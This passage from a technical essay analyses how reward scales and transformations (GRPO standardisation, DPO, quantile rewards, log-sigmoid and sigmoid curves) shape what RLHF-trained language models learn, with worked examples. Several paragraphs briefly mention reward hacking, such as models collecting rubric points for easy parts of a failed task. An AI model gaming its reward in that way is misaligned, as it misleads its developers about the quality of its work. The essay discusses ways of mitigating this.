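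A nonlinear change to the scale does affect training. If a group contains each of the three responses once, the original scores give advantages of −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34, and the compressed scores give −1.34, 0.27 and 1.07. The middle response's advantage changes sign, so a training step makes that response less likely with the original scores and more likely with the compressed ones.

When GRPO uses groups of two, the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so only the order matters. Vojnovic and Yun show that with very large groups, GRPO maximises the gain in average reward divided by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. The effect is harder to describe for group sizes in between. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that, when the reward includes a bonus for diverse answers, standardisation changes the probabilities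 that training settles on by up to 0.19, with no steady trend as groups get larger.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. In the earlier example, labellers noticed a spelling mistake 99% of the time and dangerous medical advice 80% of the time, which gave reward gaps of 4.6 and 1.4. With a fixed penalty, training discourages the spelling mistake more strongly. In GRPO, a group with equal numbers of good and bad answers has advantages of 1 and −1 on either prompt, so the two gaps have the same effect.

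If the noise in people's choices varies from prompt to prompt, weighting the prompts equally loses no information that comparisons could have supplied, because people's comparisons then can't be used to tell which of two prompts has the larger gap between responses. But the equal weights come from the spread of the scores in each group, which also changes as the model learns, rather than from evidence that the two improvements are equally important.

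The effect is easiest to see when a program marks each answer right or wrong. Each prompt then has only one gap between scores, so stretching the scale unevenly cannot change the relative sizes of gaps within a prompt. Standardisation still changes how training trades off one prompt against another. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) explain that with large groups, standardisation replaces a prompt's success rate $p$ in the objective with $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Raising a success rate from 50% to 60% then adds 0.20 to the objective, while raising it from 5% to 15% or from 85% to 95% adds 0.34.

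On a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that this division raises the share of the training signal that comes from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division and so avoids the reweighting. In a simulated run with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO made little progress on them.

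GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards may make little difference in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports training a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems for 80 steps. Accuracy was 52.6% with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without the division or the usual adjustment for length. Those two runs differed from each other by 1.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the larger of their gaps from the standard run, 1.8 points.

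Developers can also divide rewards by a single standard deviation for the whole batch of prompts. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares this option with the others. Like a fixed KL budget, dividing this way removes the rewards' common unit but keeps the relative sizes of reward gaps on different prompts.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model whose scores one could transform. It starts from the training formula, which implies that a reward gap equals $\beta$ times the change in the log odds of the two responses. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the language model's probabilities, which Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, write as

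$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\right).$$

DPO's loss includes the logistic link. Suppose people choose the middle response over the worst 73% of the time, the best over the middle 88% and the best over the worst 95%, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With unlimited data and $\beta=1$, DPO gives the best response a probability of 84%, the same as KL-penalised training does.

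If people's errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rewards would lead them to choose the middle option over the worst 84% of the time and the best over the middle 97.7% of the time. If people compared only those two pairs, DPO would convert these frequencies into gaps of 1.7 and 3.8, a ratio of 2.3 instead of 2.

Developers sometimes use a reward model to label the pairs for DPO. If the higher-scoring response always wins, the original and compressed scores produce identical labels. The loss then keeps falling as the winner's odds grow, so with unlimited training the model always gives the best response, whatever the value of $\beta$. Calandriello and colleagues describe an alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the reward in the training formula with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed policy. This probability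 can't exceed 1, so the penalty still has an effect when the labels contain no noise.

### Quantile rewards

A reward model's scores can be converted to a similar scale by replacing each response's score with its quantile reward, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower, with ties counting as half. In the example, the worst, middle and best responses have quantile rewards of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6.

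Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, prove that quantile rewards keep the order of the original rewards and stay the same when any strictly increasing transformation is applied to the original rewards. Training on quantile rewards with a KL penalty maximises the model's win rate against the reference policy, minus the penalty. With $\beta=0.19$, which uses about the same KL budget as before, the model gives the three responses 2%, 14% and 83% of the time with either set of scores.

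There is also a computational benefit. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the fact that quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the reference policy's responses all have different rewards. The normalising constant $Z(x)$ in the training formula is then the same for every prompt:

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right).$$

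With raw rewards, $Z(x)$ depends heavily on rare responses with very high scores. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if the rewards followed a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ were 0.1, a reasonable estimate of $Z(x)$ would require about $10^{40}$ samples. Quantile rewards also let developers compare values of $\beta$ across tasks, because the reward always has the same range.

The table summarises the methods, and its last two columns list results for the worst, middle and best responses, in that order. Rank advantages come from a version of GRPO that replaces standardised rewards with evenly spaced numbers.

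| Method | Changes to the reward that leave the result the same | Original scores (0, 1, 3) | Compressed scores (0, 1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | Any increasing transformation, separately for each prompt | 1%, 19%, 80% | 1%, 19%, 80% |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | A constant for each prompt | 4%, 11%, 84% | 12%, 33%, 55% |
| KL budget of 0.57 | A constant for each prompt and one positive factor for all prompts | 4%, 11%, 84% | 1%, 18%, 81% |
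| GRPO, one group of three | A constant and a positive factor for each prompt | Advantages −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 | Advantages −1.34, 0.27, 1.07 |
| GRPO, groups of two | Any increasing transformation, separately for each prompt | Better +1, worse −1 | Better +1, worse −1 |
| Rank advantages, one group of three | Any increasing transformation, separately for each prompt | Advantages −2, 0, 2 | Advantages −2, 0, 2 |
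| Quantile reward, $\beta=0.19$ | Any increasing transformation, separately for each prompt | 2%, 14%, 83% | 2%, 14%, 83% |
| DPO, $\beta=1$ | None to test: the loss converts choices into gaps with a logistic link | 4%, 11%, 84% if the choices follow these rewards | 12%, 33%, 55% if the choices follow these rewards |

### Ranking responses and ranking policies

Suppose a developer has to choose between a policy that always gives the middle response and one that gives the worst response half the time and the best the other half. With the original scores, the steady policy has an average reward of 1 and the mixed one 1.5. With the compressed scores, the averages are 1 and 0.75, so the ranking reverses. If the policies are instead compared head to head and the higher score wins, each policy wins half the time with either set of scores.

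As with average happiness, the reversal is possible because the mixed policy is more likely than the steady one to give the best response and also more likely to give the worst. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing whether the step from worst to middle is larger than the step from middle to best, which a ranking of the responses doesn't show.

The right choice can differ between tasks even if the responses are ranked in the same order. Most people would want the steady policy if the worst response is dangerous medical advice, the middle one is a suggestion to see a doctor and the best one is a correct diagnosis. Someone collecting ideas for a slogan might prefer the mixed policy, because they can throw the bad ones away.

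One response is to evaluate policies only by win rate. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, set two conditions for an evaluation based on preference data. When two policies each give a single response, the evaluation must rise with the probability that people prefer the first policy's response. It must also weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only one family of evaluations meets both conditions:

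$$\mathbb{E}\left[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $y$ comes from the policy under evaluation, $y_0$ from a policy chosen for comparison, and $h$ is any strictly increasing function.

If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. If $h$ takes the log odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the result is the average reward minus a constant. These two measures can rank policies differently, much as pooled choices and average preference gave different results for the joking answer. A policy that wins most comparisons narrowly and loses the rest badly can have the higher win rate but the lower average reward. The theorem therefore narrows the choice of evaluation but does not determine the curvature of $h$.

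Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also favour win rate. They argue that if rewards can be observed only through comparisons, it is unclear whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering of responses. They measure a reward model's error by how often it misorders two typical responses, and prove that when this error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal for win rate. They also show that a small error of this kind does not guarantee a small loss of average reward.

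Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are dangerous, and the reward model ranks these above all the others, which it orders correctly. It misorders only about 2% of pairs. Best-of-4 returns a dangerous response 4% of the time, which lowers its win rate against the reference policy by about three percentage points. The win rate falls by the same amount whether a dangerous response is slightly worse than the others or catastrophic.

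Anyone who thinks that only the order exists should conclude that neither the steady nor the mixed policy is better. Win rate gives a definite answer, a tie, because it treats the two steps as equal. Win rate is therefore a cardinal scale too, and its use also needs a justification.

### The case for using only ranks

The main argument for discarding gap sizes is that reward models estimate order more reliably than gap sizes. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *GOPO* for their version of GRPO, which gives the best response in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on summarisation, chat and instruction-following tasks. On summarisation and chat, rank-based training reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. When GPT-5 compared answers from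 the rank-trained and GRPO-trained 8-billion-parameter models, it preferred the rank-trained model's answers 46% to 61% of the time, depending on the task, the training step and how randomly the models sampled.

However, ranks may account for only part of this gain. With groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.7 times as large as in GRPO, which makes the updates larger at the same learning rate. Choi and colleagues link these larger updates to faster learning. Comparing the methods with equally large advantages would better show how much the ranks contribute.

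Matrenok and colleagues also compare their quantile method with REBEL, which fits a language model to the raw reward gaps. Across two models and two datasets, the quantile method's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark was 4 to 10 percentage points higher. On programming problems, its solutions passed 32.7% of the tests on average, compared with 26.1% for REBEL. These differences are large, but the change of scale may explain only part of them, because REBEL also learns from pairs of responses instead of single ones.

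Ranks exaggerate small differences when all the responses are about equally good. Scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.503 have the same ranks as 0, 1 and 3, and also the same standardised advantages. If the small differences are errors, the model being trained learns from them as strongly as from real differences in quality. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this for failures in training image generators, where scores kept rising while the pictures became oversaturated or unnaturally dark.

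Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates, found by having another model compare every pair of images in a group. This improved results on their benchmark by 5.84% overall. Small differences can still have large effects, because the win rates in a group of nearly identical images can range from 0 to 1, and the method standardises them again. The improvement therefore probably depends on the comparison model ordering close pairs more accurately than the old scores did. Choi and colleagues also want to amplify small differences, provided they are reliable. Rank-based training seems reasonable when small differences are reliable, but ranks alone cannot show whether they are.

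### A quantile scale also has a curvature

Quantile rewards don't depend on the curvature of the reward model's scores, but the reference policy gives them a curvature of their own. If the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution, going from the average to one standard deviation above it raises the quantile reward by 0.34. The next standard deviation adds 0.14 and the one after that 0.02. The gains shrink this sharply only because the reference policy rarely produces very good responses, so they aren't evidence of diminishing returns.

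A different reference policy can change which gap is larger. It can also change which of the steady and mixed policies has the higher win rate against the reference, as the next table shows.

| Reference probabilities (worst, middle, best) | Quantile rewards | Win rate of the steady policy | Win rate of the mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.30, 0.75, 0.95 | 75% | 62.5% |
| A third each | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 | 50% | 50% |
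| 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | 25% | 37.5% |

Everyone's opinion of the three responses is the same in every row, but the lower gap is more than twice the upper one in the first row and less than half of it in the last.

Quantiles are also imprecise for the best responses, which matter most in training. Balashankar and colleagues estimate them by sampling 100 reference responses per prompt. A response that beats 99.9% of the reference policy's responses will beat all 100 samples about nine times in ten and score 1, the same as a response far better than anything the reference policy could write. More samples would help separate the 99.9% response from merely good ones, but the far better response still couldn't score above 1.

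A developer can apply a function to the quantile reward, and the result will still depend only on ranks. Training on the logarithm of the quantile reward with $\beta=1/(n-1)$ reproduces best-of-n when each individual response is very unlikely. On this logarithmic scale, going from the 10th percentile to the 20th is worth as much as going from the 40th to the 80th. Best-of-n therefore corresponds to a reward with diminishing returns in the quantile, although it does not use the sizes of the gaps between the reward model's scores.

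The choice of curve matters less when the penalty is weak. With $\beta=1$, 15% of the trained model's responses fall in the reference policy's top tenth if it trains on the quantile, and 19% if it trains on the logarithm. With $\beta=0.01$, both figures exceed 99.99%. Matrenok and colleagues prove that for a class of increasing curves, the choice stops affecting the best policy when $\beta$ is small enough. In early experiments, though, the logarithm performed slightly worse, which they attribute to its effect on training.

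Balashankar and colleagues choose the curve according to how the model's responses will be used. If a system will draw four responses and return the best, a bad response matters little, so training should concentrate on the top of the scale. They find that $e^{10u}$, where $u$ is the quantile reward, works well for this. If an attacker will draw four responses and use the most harmful, training should concentrate on the bottom, and $-e^{-10u}$ works well. The first curve has increasing returns and the second has diminishing returns, even though the preference data are the same. In experiments, matching the curve to the use raised the relevant win rates by up to 3% to 8% over the best competing methods.

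### Two meanings of reward shaping

Reinforcement learning already had a well-known theory of reward shaping, but it concerns a different kind of change. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked which bonuses a designer could add to speed up learning without changing the best behaviour. Their answer was to assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every situation $s$, and to add

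$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor applied to later rewards.

Suppose a language model writes an outline and then an essay, and rewards are not discounted. The potential $\Phi$ is 0 for the bare prompt, 5 once the outline is complete and 0 at the end. The model earns 5 extra points for the outline and loses them when it finishes the essay, so its total reward is unchanged. In general, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. If the last is 0, potential-based shaping changes the total reward of every complete response to a given prompt by the same amount, $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$. It therefore preserves the reward gaps between those responses and the solution of KL-penalised training.

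Work on RLHF often uses "reward shaping" to mean applying a monotone transformation to a response's total reward, which changes the gaps between rewards. If there were no penalty and the model could give any response to any prompt, the best policy would stay the same, because each prompt's highest-reward response would not change. With a KL penalty, or when improving the answer to one prompt makes another worse, the best policy generally changes. For example, the log-sigmoid transformation shrinks gaps between high rewards much more than gaps between low ones, so it alters what the model learns to do. The guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply to it.

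## The argument for giving rewards diminishing returns

A developer who transforms the reward needs a reason to choose one curve over another. The best-known argument for the log-sigmoid comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, who say that Bradley-Terry rewards fail to capture diminishing utility. They illustrate this with three responses to one prompt. The second is much better than the first and the third only slightly better than the second, yet the two reward gaps are the same. They propose training on

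$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

instead of $r$, where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of a chosen reference response to the same prompt. For answers scored 0, 2 and 4, with the middle one as the reference response, the new values are −2.13, −0.69 and −0.13. The two equal gaps become 1.43 and 0.57.

The illustration depends on the reader's sense of how large each improvement is. Lange wanted economists to use this kind of judgment, but preference labels don't record it. The derivation of the formula starts instead from a definition of what training should achieve.

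### Deriving the log-sigmoid

The derivation builds on *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), which treats the reference policy as a prior belief and the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence that updates it. The paper separates choosing a target distribution from training a model to match it. Exponentiating the reward is the standard way to choose the target, but there are others. If a chatbot must never swear, for example, the developer can set the probability of every response containing a swear word to 0 and rescale the rest to sum to 1.

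Wang and colleagues imagine a yes-or-no verdict $G$ on whether a response is good. Their target is the distribution of the reference policy's responses given that the verdict is yes. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y\mid x,G=1)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(G=1\mid x,y).$$

One could sample from this distribution by drawing a response from the reference policy, getting a verdict on it, and drawing again if the verdict is negative. Wang and colleagues raise the last factor to the power $1/\beta$ to control how strongly the verdict counts.

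KL-penalised training on a utility $u$ produces a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$. This matches the target if

$$u(x,y)=\log p(G=1\mid x,y).$$

Wang and colleagues call a response "good" if a person would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, and they propose its logarithm as the utility.

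Suppose again that the reference policy gives the answers scored 0, 2 and 4 with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With the middle answer as the reference response, the three answers have a 12%, 50% and 88% chance of a favourable verdict. Multiplying the policy's probabilities by these chances and rescaling gives new probabilities of 23%, 48% and 28%, whereas training on the raw reward with $\beta=1$ gave 7%, 27% and 66%.

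A smaller $\beta$ also has a simple interpretation when $1/\beta$ is a whole number. With $\beta=0.1$, the target multiplies each response's probability by $p^{10}$, the chance that ten independent judges would all prefer the response to the reference. Best-of-n sampling is similar, because the winning response has to beat $n-1$ other draws from the reference policy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the logarithm in the equivalent reward pushes the model away from bad responses more strongly than it pushes it toward excellent ones.

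### Two responses that nearly always win

Wang and colleagues illustrate the transformation by comparing a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. If a response beats the reference with probability $p$, then $e^{r-r_{\text{ref}}}=p/(1-p)$, which is its odds of winning. With $\beta=1$, training on the raw reward multiplies the probability of generating a response by its odds of winning, up to a constant, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by the response's probability of winning. The odds rise from 99 to 999, so the raw reward favours the second response by a factor of about 10. The probability of winning rises from 0.99 to 0.999, so the transformed reward favours the second response by a factor of about 1.01.

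In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raise the same concern that, with raw rewards, a small increase in a near-certain preference counts as much as a large increase near 50%. Raising the probability that one response is preferred from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%.

Wang and colleagues argue that if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses. This is hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model, which their theorem assumes. The two rewards differ by $\ln(999/99)$, or about 2.3, so the model predicts that people comparing the responses directly would choose the second 91% of the time. Either the model fails for such one-sided comparisons, or people can usually tell the two responses apart.

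Even if people can tell the 99% and 99.9% responses apart, win rates don't show whether the difference is trivial or serious. Suppose the reference is a garbled answer about a medicine, the 99% response is fluent but gives the wrong dose, and the 99.9% response gives the right one. Both are far better than the garbled answer, so the transformed reward is nearly the same for both.

The second reason Wang and colleagues give is that a learned reward model probably can't distinguish the two responses reliably. This is a good reason for caution, but it concerns errors in the reward model, and a response can be hard to score without being of little extra value. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a correction aimed at such errors. If the developer's uncertainty about a reward is normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the cautious reward is

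$$\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta=1$ and two responses have estimated rewards of 4 and 6. If their standard deviations are 0.5 and 2, the cautious rewards are 3.9 and 4.0, so the gap falls from 2 to about 0.1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the gap is still 2. The log-sigmoid would shrink the gap by the same amount in both cases, because it depends on the estimated rewards but not on their uncertainty.

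### Where the curvature comes from

The slope of the transformed reward is

$$\frac{du}{dr}=1-\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is the probability that the reference response wins. Far below the reference the slope is close to 1, at the reference it is one half, and 4 points above it is 0.02. The curve flattens because a probability can't exceed 1, so a response that nearly everyone prefers to the reference has almost no room to improve.

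How sharply the transformed reward flattens depends on how noisy the labellers' judgments are. If the labellers became more careful and the noise halved, all the fitted reward gaps would double, and the answers scored 0, 2 and 4 would score 0, 4 and 8. With the middle answer still the reference, the transformed gaps would be 3.3 and 0.67 instead of 1.43 and 0.57. The lower gap would be 4.9 times the upper one instead of 2.5 times, although the answers would be of the same quality.

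In their introduction, Wang and colleagues define a good response as one whose reward exceeds a reference value. Taken literally, this makes each response either good or not, and the target is the reference policy restricted to responses above that cut-off. With a cut-off of 1, the three answers would have probabilities of 0%, 75% and 25%. Applying any increasing transformation to both the rewards and the cut-off would not change these probabilities. The smooth log-sigmoid curve appears only when a noisy human preference replaces the fixed cut-off.

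The labels determine, at most, the probability $p$ that a response beats the reference. A developer can then train on $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ (the raw reward up to a constant), $\log p$ (the log-sigmoid) or $p$ itself. All three are consistent with the same labels. Choosing among them means choosing the function $h$ that Zhang and Ranganath's theorem leaves unspecified.

Wang and colleagues say that any monotone transformation preserves the ranking of responses, yet they treat reward gaps as log odds, which only a particular scale allows. These statements are compatible because they apply to different steps. The scale matters when rewards are converted into probabilities. If a developer doubled all the rewards before applying the log-sigmoid, a response that beats the reference 90% of the time would count as beating it 98.8% of the time. After that conversion, the developer can train on any increasing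 function of the probabilities without changing the ranking. With a KL penalty, though, these functions generally lead to different policies, so the fact that the log-sigmoid preserves the ranking is no reason to prefer it to the others.

### Choosing the reference response

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so a curve applied directly to the reward would flatten at an arbitrary place on each prompt. The developer has to remove the constant first, which can be done by subtracting the reward of another response to the same prompt. The next table shows how much the result depends on which response the developer chooses. It uses the same three answers and reference policy as before, with $\beta=1$.

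| Reward of the reference response | Lower and upper gap after the transformation | Probabilities after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 and 0.11 | 45%, 40%, 15% |
| 2 | 1.43 and 0.57 | 23%, 48%, 28% |
| 4 | 1.89 and 1.43 | 11%, 37%, 52% |
| 10 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 7%, 27%, 66% |

With a reference far above all three answers, the transformation has almost no effect. With the worst answer as the reference, the gap between the middle and best answers nearly disappears. After training, the most likely answer is the worst one in the first row, the middle one in the second and the best one in the others.

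Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good, achievable by the model, and in a range where the reward model is still informative. For helpfulness, they use the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards on each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses. For harmlessness, they use a stock refusal. These choices are sensible, but no comparison between responses shows that improvements start to matter less at the 85th percentile.

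### A sigmoid gives the opposite verdict

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, train on $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, without the logarithm. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response beats the reference, and they can average it over several reference responses. They want the reward to be bounded, because very large rewards destabilise training and can stop reflecting quality, and to rise quickly at first and then level off. The sigmoid is steepest where the response and the reference have equal rewards, which is roughly where training begins.

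Both curves have diminishing returns above the reference, but below it the log-sigmoid still has diminishing returns while the sigmoid has increasing ones. If the reference is the best of the three answers, the centred rewards are −4, −2 and 0. The step from −4 to −2 is worth 1.89 on the log-sigmoid and 0.10 on the sigmoid, and the step from −2 to 0 is worth 1.43 and 0.38. The curves differ in this way even though they rank the answers identically and use the same win probabilities.

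The disagreement affects which policies a developer would choose. The steady policy, which always gives the middle answer, has the same average raw reward as the mixed policy, which gives the worst or the best answer with equal probability. The steady policy has the higher average on the log-sigmoid (−2.13 against −2.36), but the mixed policy has the higher average on the sigmoid (0.26 against 0.12).

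Research on human utility might settle the matter. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. From choices about monetary gambles, they estimated that a typical person values a gain of $z$ at $z^{0.88}$ and a loss of $z$ at $-2.25z^{0.88}$. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, but losses matter more than equal gains.

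*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on prospect theory. It replaces the theory's power function with a sigmoid, which is easier to optimise and also flattens in both directions. Prospect theory would support diminishing returns above the reference point and increasing returns below it if it applied directly to reward, but its estimates concern money, and a point of reward is a unit of log odds. The paper adds a similar caveat that its implied reward is already a logarithm and so may not need another concave curve. It also proves that preference data cannot identify the values prospect theory would assign if the reference point is fixed, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged.

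Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow their curve from economics. They start from the Inada conditions, under which an extra piece of bread is worth an enormous amount to someone with none and almost nothing to someone with an unlimited supply. Their transformation is a straight line below a threshold $\tau$ and flattens above it:

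$$u(r)=\begin{cases}b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau,\\[2pt] \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r>\tau,\end{cases}$$

with a logarithm in place of the second formula when $\gamma=1$. They tried several settings and kept the one with the best average win rate on validation data, which was $b=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\tau=0$.

The economic analogy doesn't establish that reward has diminishing utility. We can ask what the next loaf of bread is worth, but reward has no comparable unit of supply. The threshold is a further problem. Wang and colleagues object that a fixed cut-off such as 0 has no consistent meaning, because the zero point can differ between prompts. A curve that gives rewards diminishing returns may still improve training.

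The table gives the value of successive two-point steps on each curve, using the last curve's threshold as the reference. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Curve | −4 to −2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Log-sigmoid | 1.89 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Prospect theory | 3.48 | 4.14 | 1.84 | 1.55 |
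| Inada-inspired | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.10 | 0.51 |

### Combining several rewards

Developers often train separate reward models for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then add the scores with fixed weights. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this can steer training towards whichever properties are easier to improve, even if each reward is valid.

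Wang and colleagues instead aim for responses that are good in every respect. The utility is then the logarithm of the probability that a response passes all the verdicts. If the verdicts on a given response are independent, that probability is the product of the separate ones, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_{i,\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Adding transformed rewards therefore works like a logical AND. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while a second beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases. The chance of beating the reference on both properties is 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second. With $\beta=1$, training on the transformed sum favours the first response by a factor of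 1.8.

Separate reward models cannot show whether the verdicts are independent, but the ranking in this example is the same either way. However the verdicts depend on each other, the chance of passing both is between 0.80 and 0.90 for the balanced response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the other.

The independence assumption can matter in closer cases. Suppose one response passes each verdict 70% of the time, and another passes one verdict 60% of the time and the other 95%. If the verdicts are independent, the second response is better, because it passes both 57% of the time and the first passes both 49% of the time. But if the verdicts are on helpfulness and accuracy, people who notice a factual error may mark the response down on both. If the same 30% of people reject the first response on both counts, it passes both 70% of the time. The second can pass both at most 60% of the time, so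 the first is better.

Similar problems arise when a language model scores a response against a rubric, a list of written criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses them by building a graph of how the criteria depend on one another and using it to adjust the scores.

When several properties are involved, rankings provide some evidence about curvature. On the raw sum, a point of one reward always compensates for a point of another. On the transformed sum, the exchange rate is the ratio of the two slopes, which is Hicks and Allen's marginal rate of substitution. For the lopsided response it is $0.55/0.01$, so a small gain on the weak property is worth 55 times as much as an equal gain on the strong one. A developer could test this exchange rate by asking people which of two responses is better overall. If people consistently chose the balanced response over the lopsided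 one, that would be evidence against the raw sum.

Overall rankings still wouldn't show whether to train on the probability of passing every verdict or on its logarithm. Both rank responses identically, but they create different incentives. Suppose a response's chance of passing one of two verdicts rises from 50% to 90%. On the logarithmic scale, this adds 0.59 to the reward regardless of the chance of passing the other verdict. On the probability scale, it adds 0.38 if that other chance is 95%, but only 0.02 if it is 5%.

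Some recent rubric methods deliberately use the second kind of incentive. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria that must hold together and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them, so a model can't collect points for the easy parts of a failed task. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), using a judge's probabilities directly has the drawback of making the score almost binary, because confident judgments are already close to 0 or 1.

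A logical AND also does not account for how bad each failure is. A response with a 1% chance of failing on harmlessness and a 10% chance of failing on helpfulness gets the same score as one with those figures reversed. Most people would prefer the first if the harm were serious. Wang and colleagues have no weights to express this preference, but they can change the references. A lower reference makes a property easier to satisfy, so its reward flattens sooner and training concentrates on the others.

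### What a stated goal can justify

The best defence of the log-sigmoid is that developers have to choose some curve, and Wang and colleagues derive theirs from an explicit goal. Training on the raw reward is also a choice of curve. With $\beta=1$, it multiplies each response's probability by its odds of beating the reference. These odds equal the average number of people in a row who would prefer the response before someone preferred the reference, which is 99 for the response that wins 99% of the time and 999 for the one that wins 99.9% of the time. A developer might care about this difference if losing to the reference meant a serious failure, because the second response fails a tenth as often. A developer who only wants a sample of the responses that people would prefer to the reference should use the log-sigmoid.

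Neither developer has to claim that human utility has a particular shape. Both can be right to use different curves even if their preference data is identical, much as a doctor and a copywriter might choose differently between a steady policy and a mixed one. Balashankar and colleagues applied the same principle when they chose the curve for quantile rewards to suit how a system would use its responses.

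This defence supports a weaker claim than Wang and colleagues' claim that Bradley-Terry rewards don't capture diminishing utility. The goal justifies training as if returns diminished, whether or not people value the later improvements less. It also has to justify the choice of reference response. If a company wants its assistant to give better answers than a competitor's, the competitor's answer is the obvious reference. The 85th percentile of a model's own responses has no such connection to what users need. When Wang and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness, they changed the references to the median or the 75th percentile, based partly on which weights had worked best for the raw rewards.

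## What reward-shaping experiments show

Language models trained on flattened rewards often give better answers than models trained on raw ones, sometimes much better ones. This might be because the flattened scale is closer to what people value. But changing the reward also affects how stable training is, how far the model moves from the reference policy and how much the reward model's errors matter, and any of these could explain the improvement.

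### Log-sigmoid rewards at equal KL divergence

Wang and colleagues tested their log-sigmoid on two public datasets from Anthropic, one with 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and the other with 42,000 of harmlessness. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model, a T5 network with 220 million parameters, and took prompts from the other half to train a small PaLM 2 language model. They repeated the training with many penalty weights to compare models at the same KL divergence. Comparing them at the same weight would have been unfair, because the log-sigmoid shrinks reward gaps and so makes a given penalty more restrictive.

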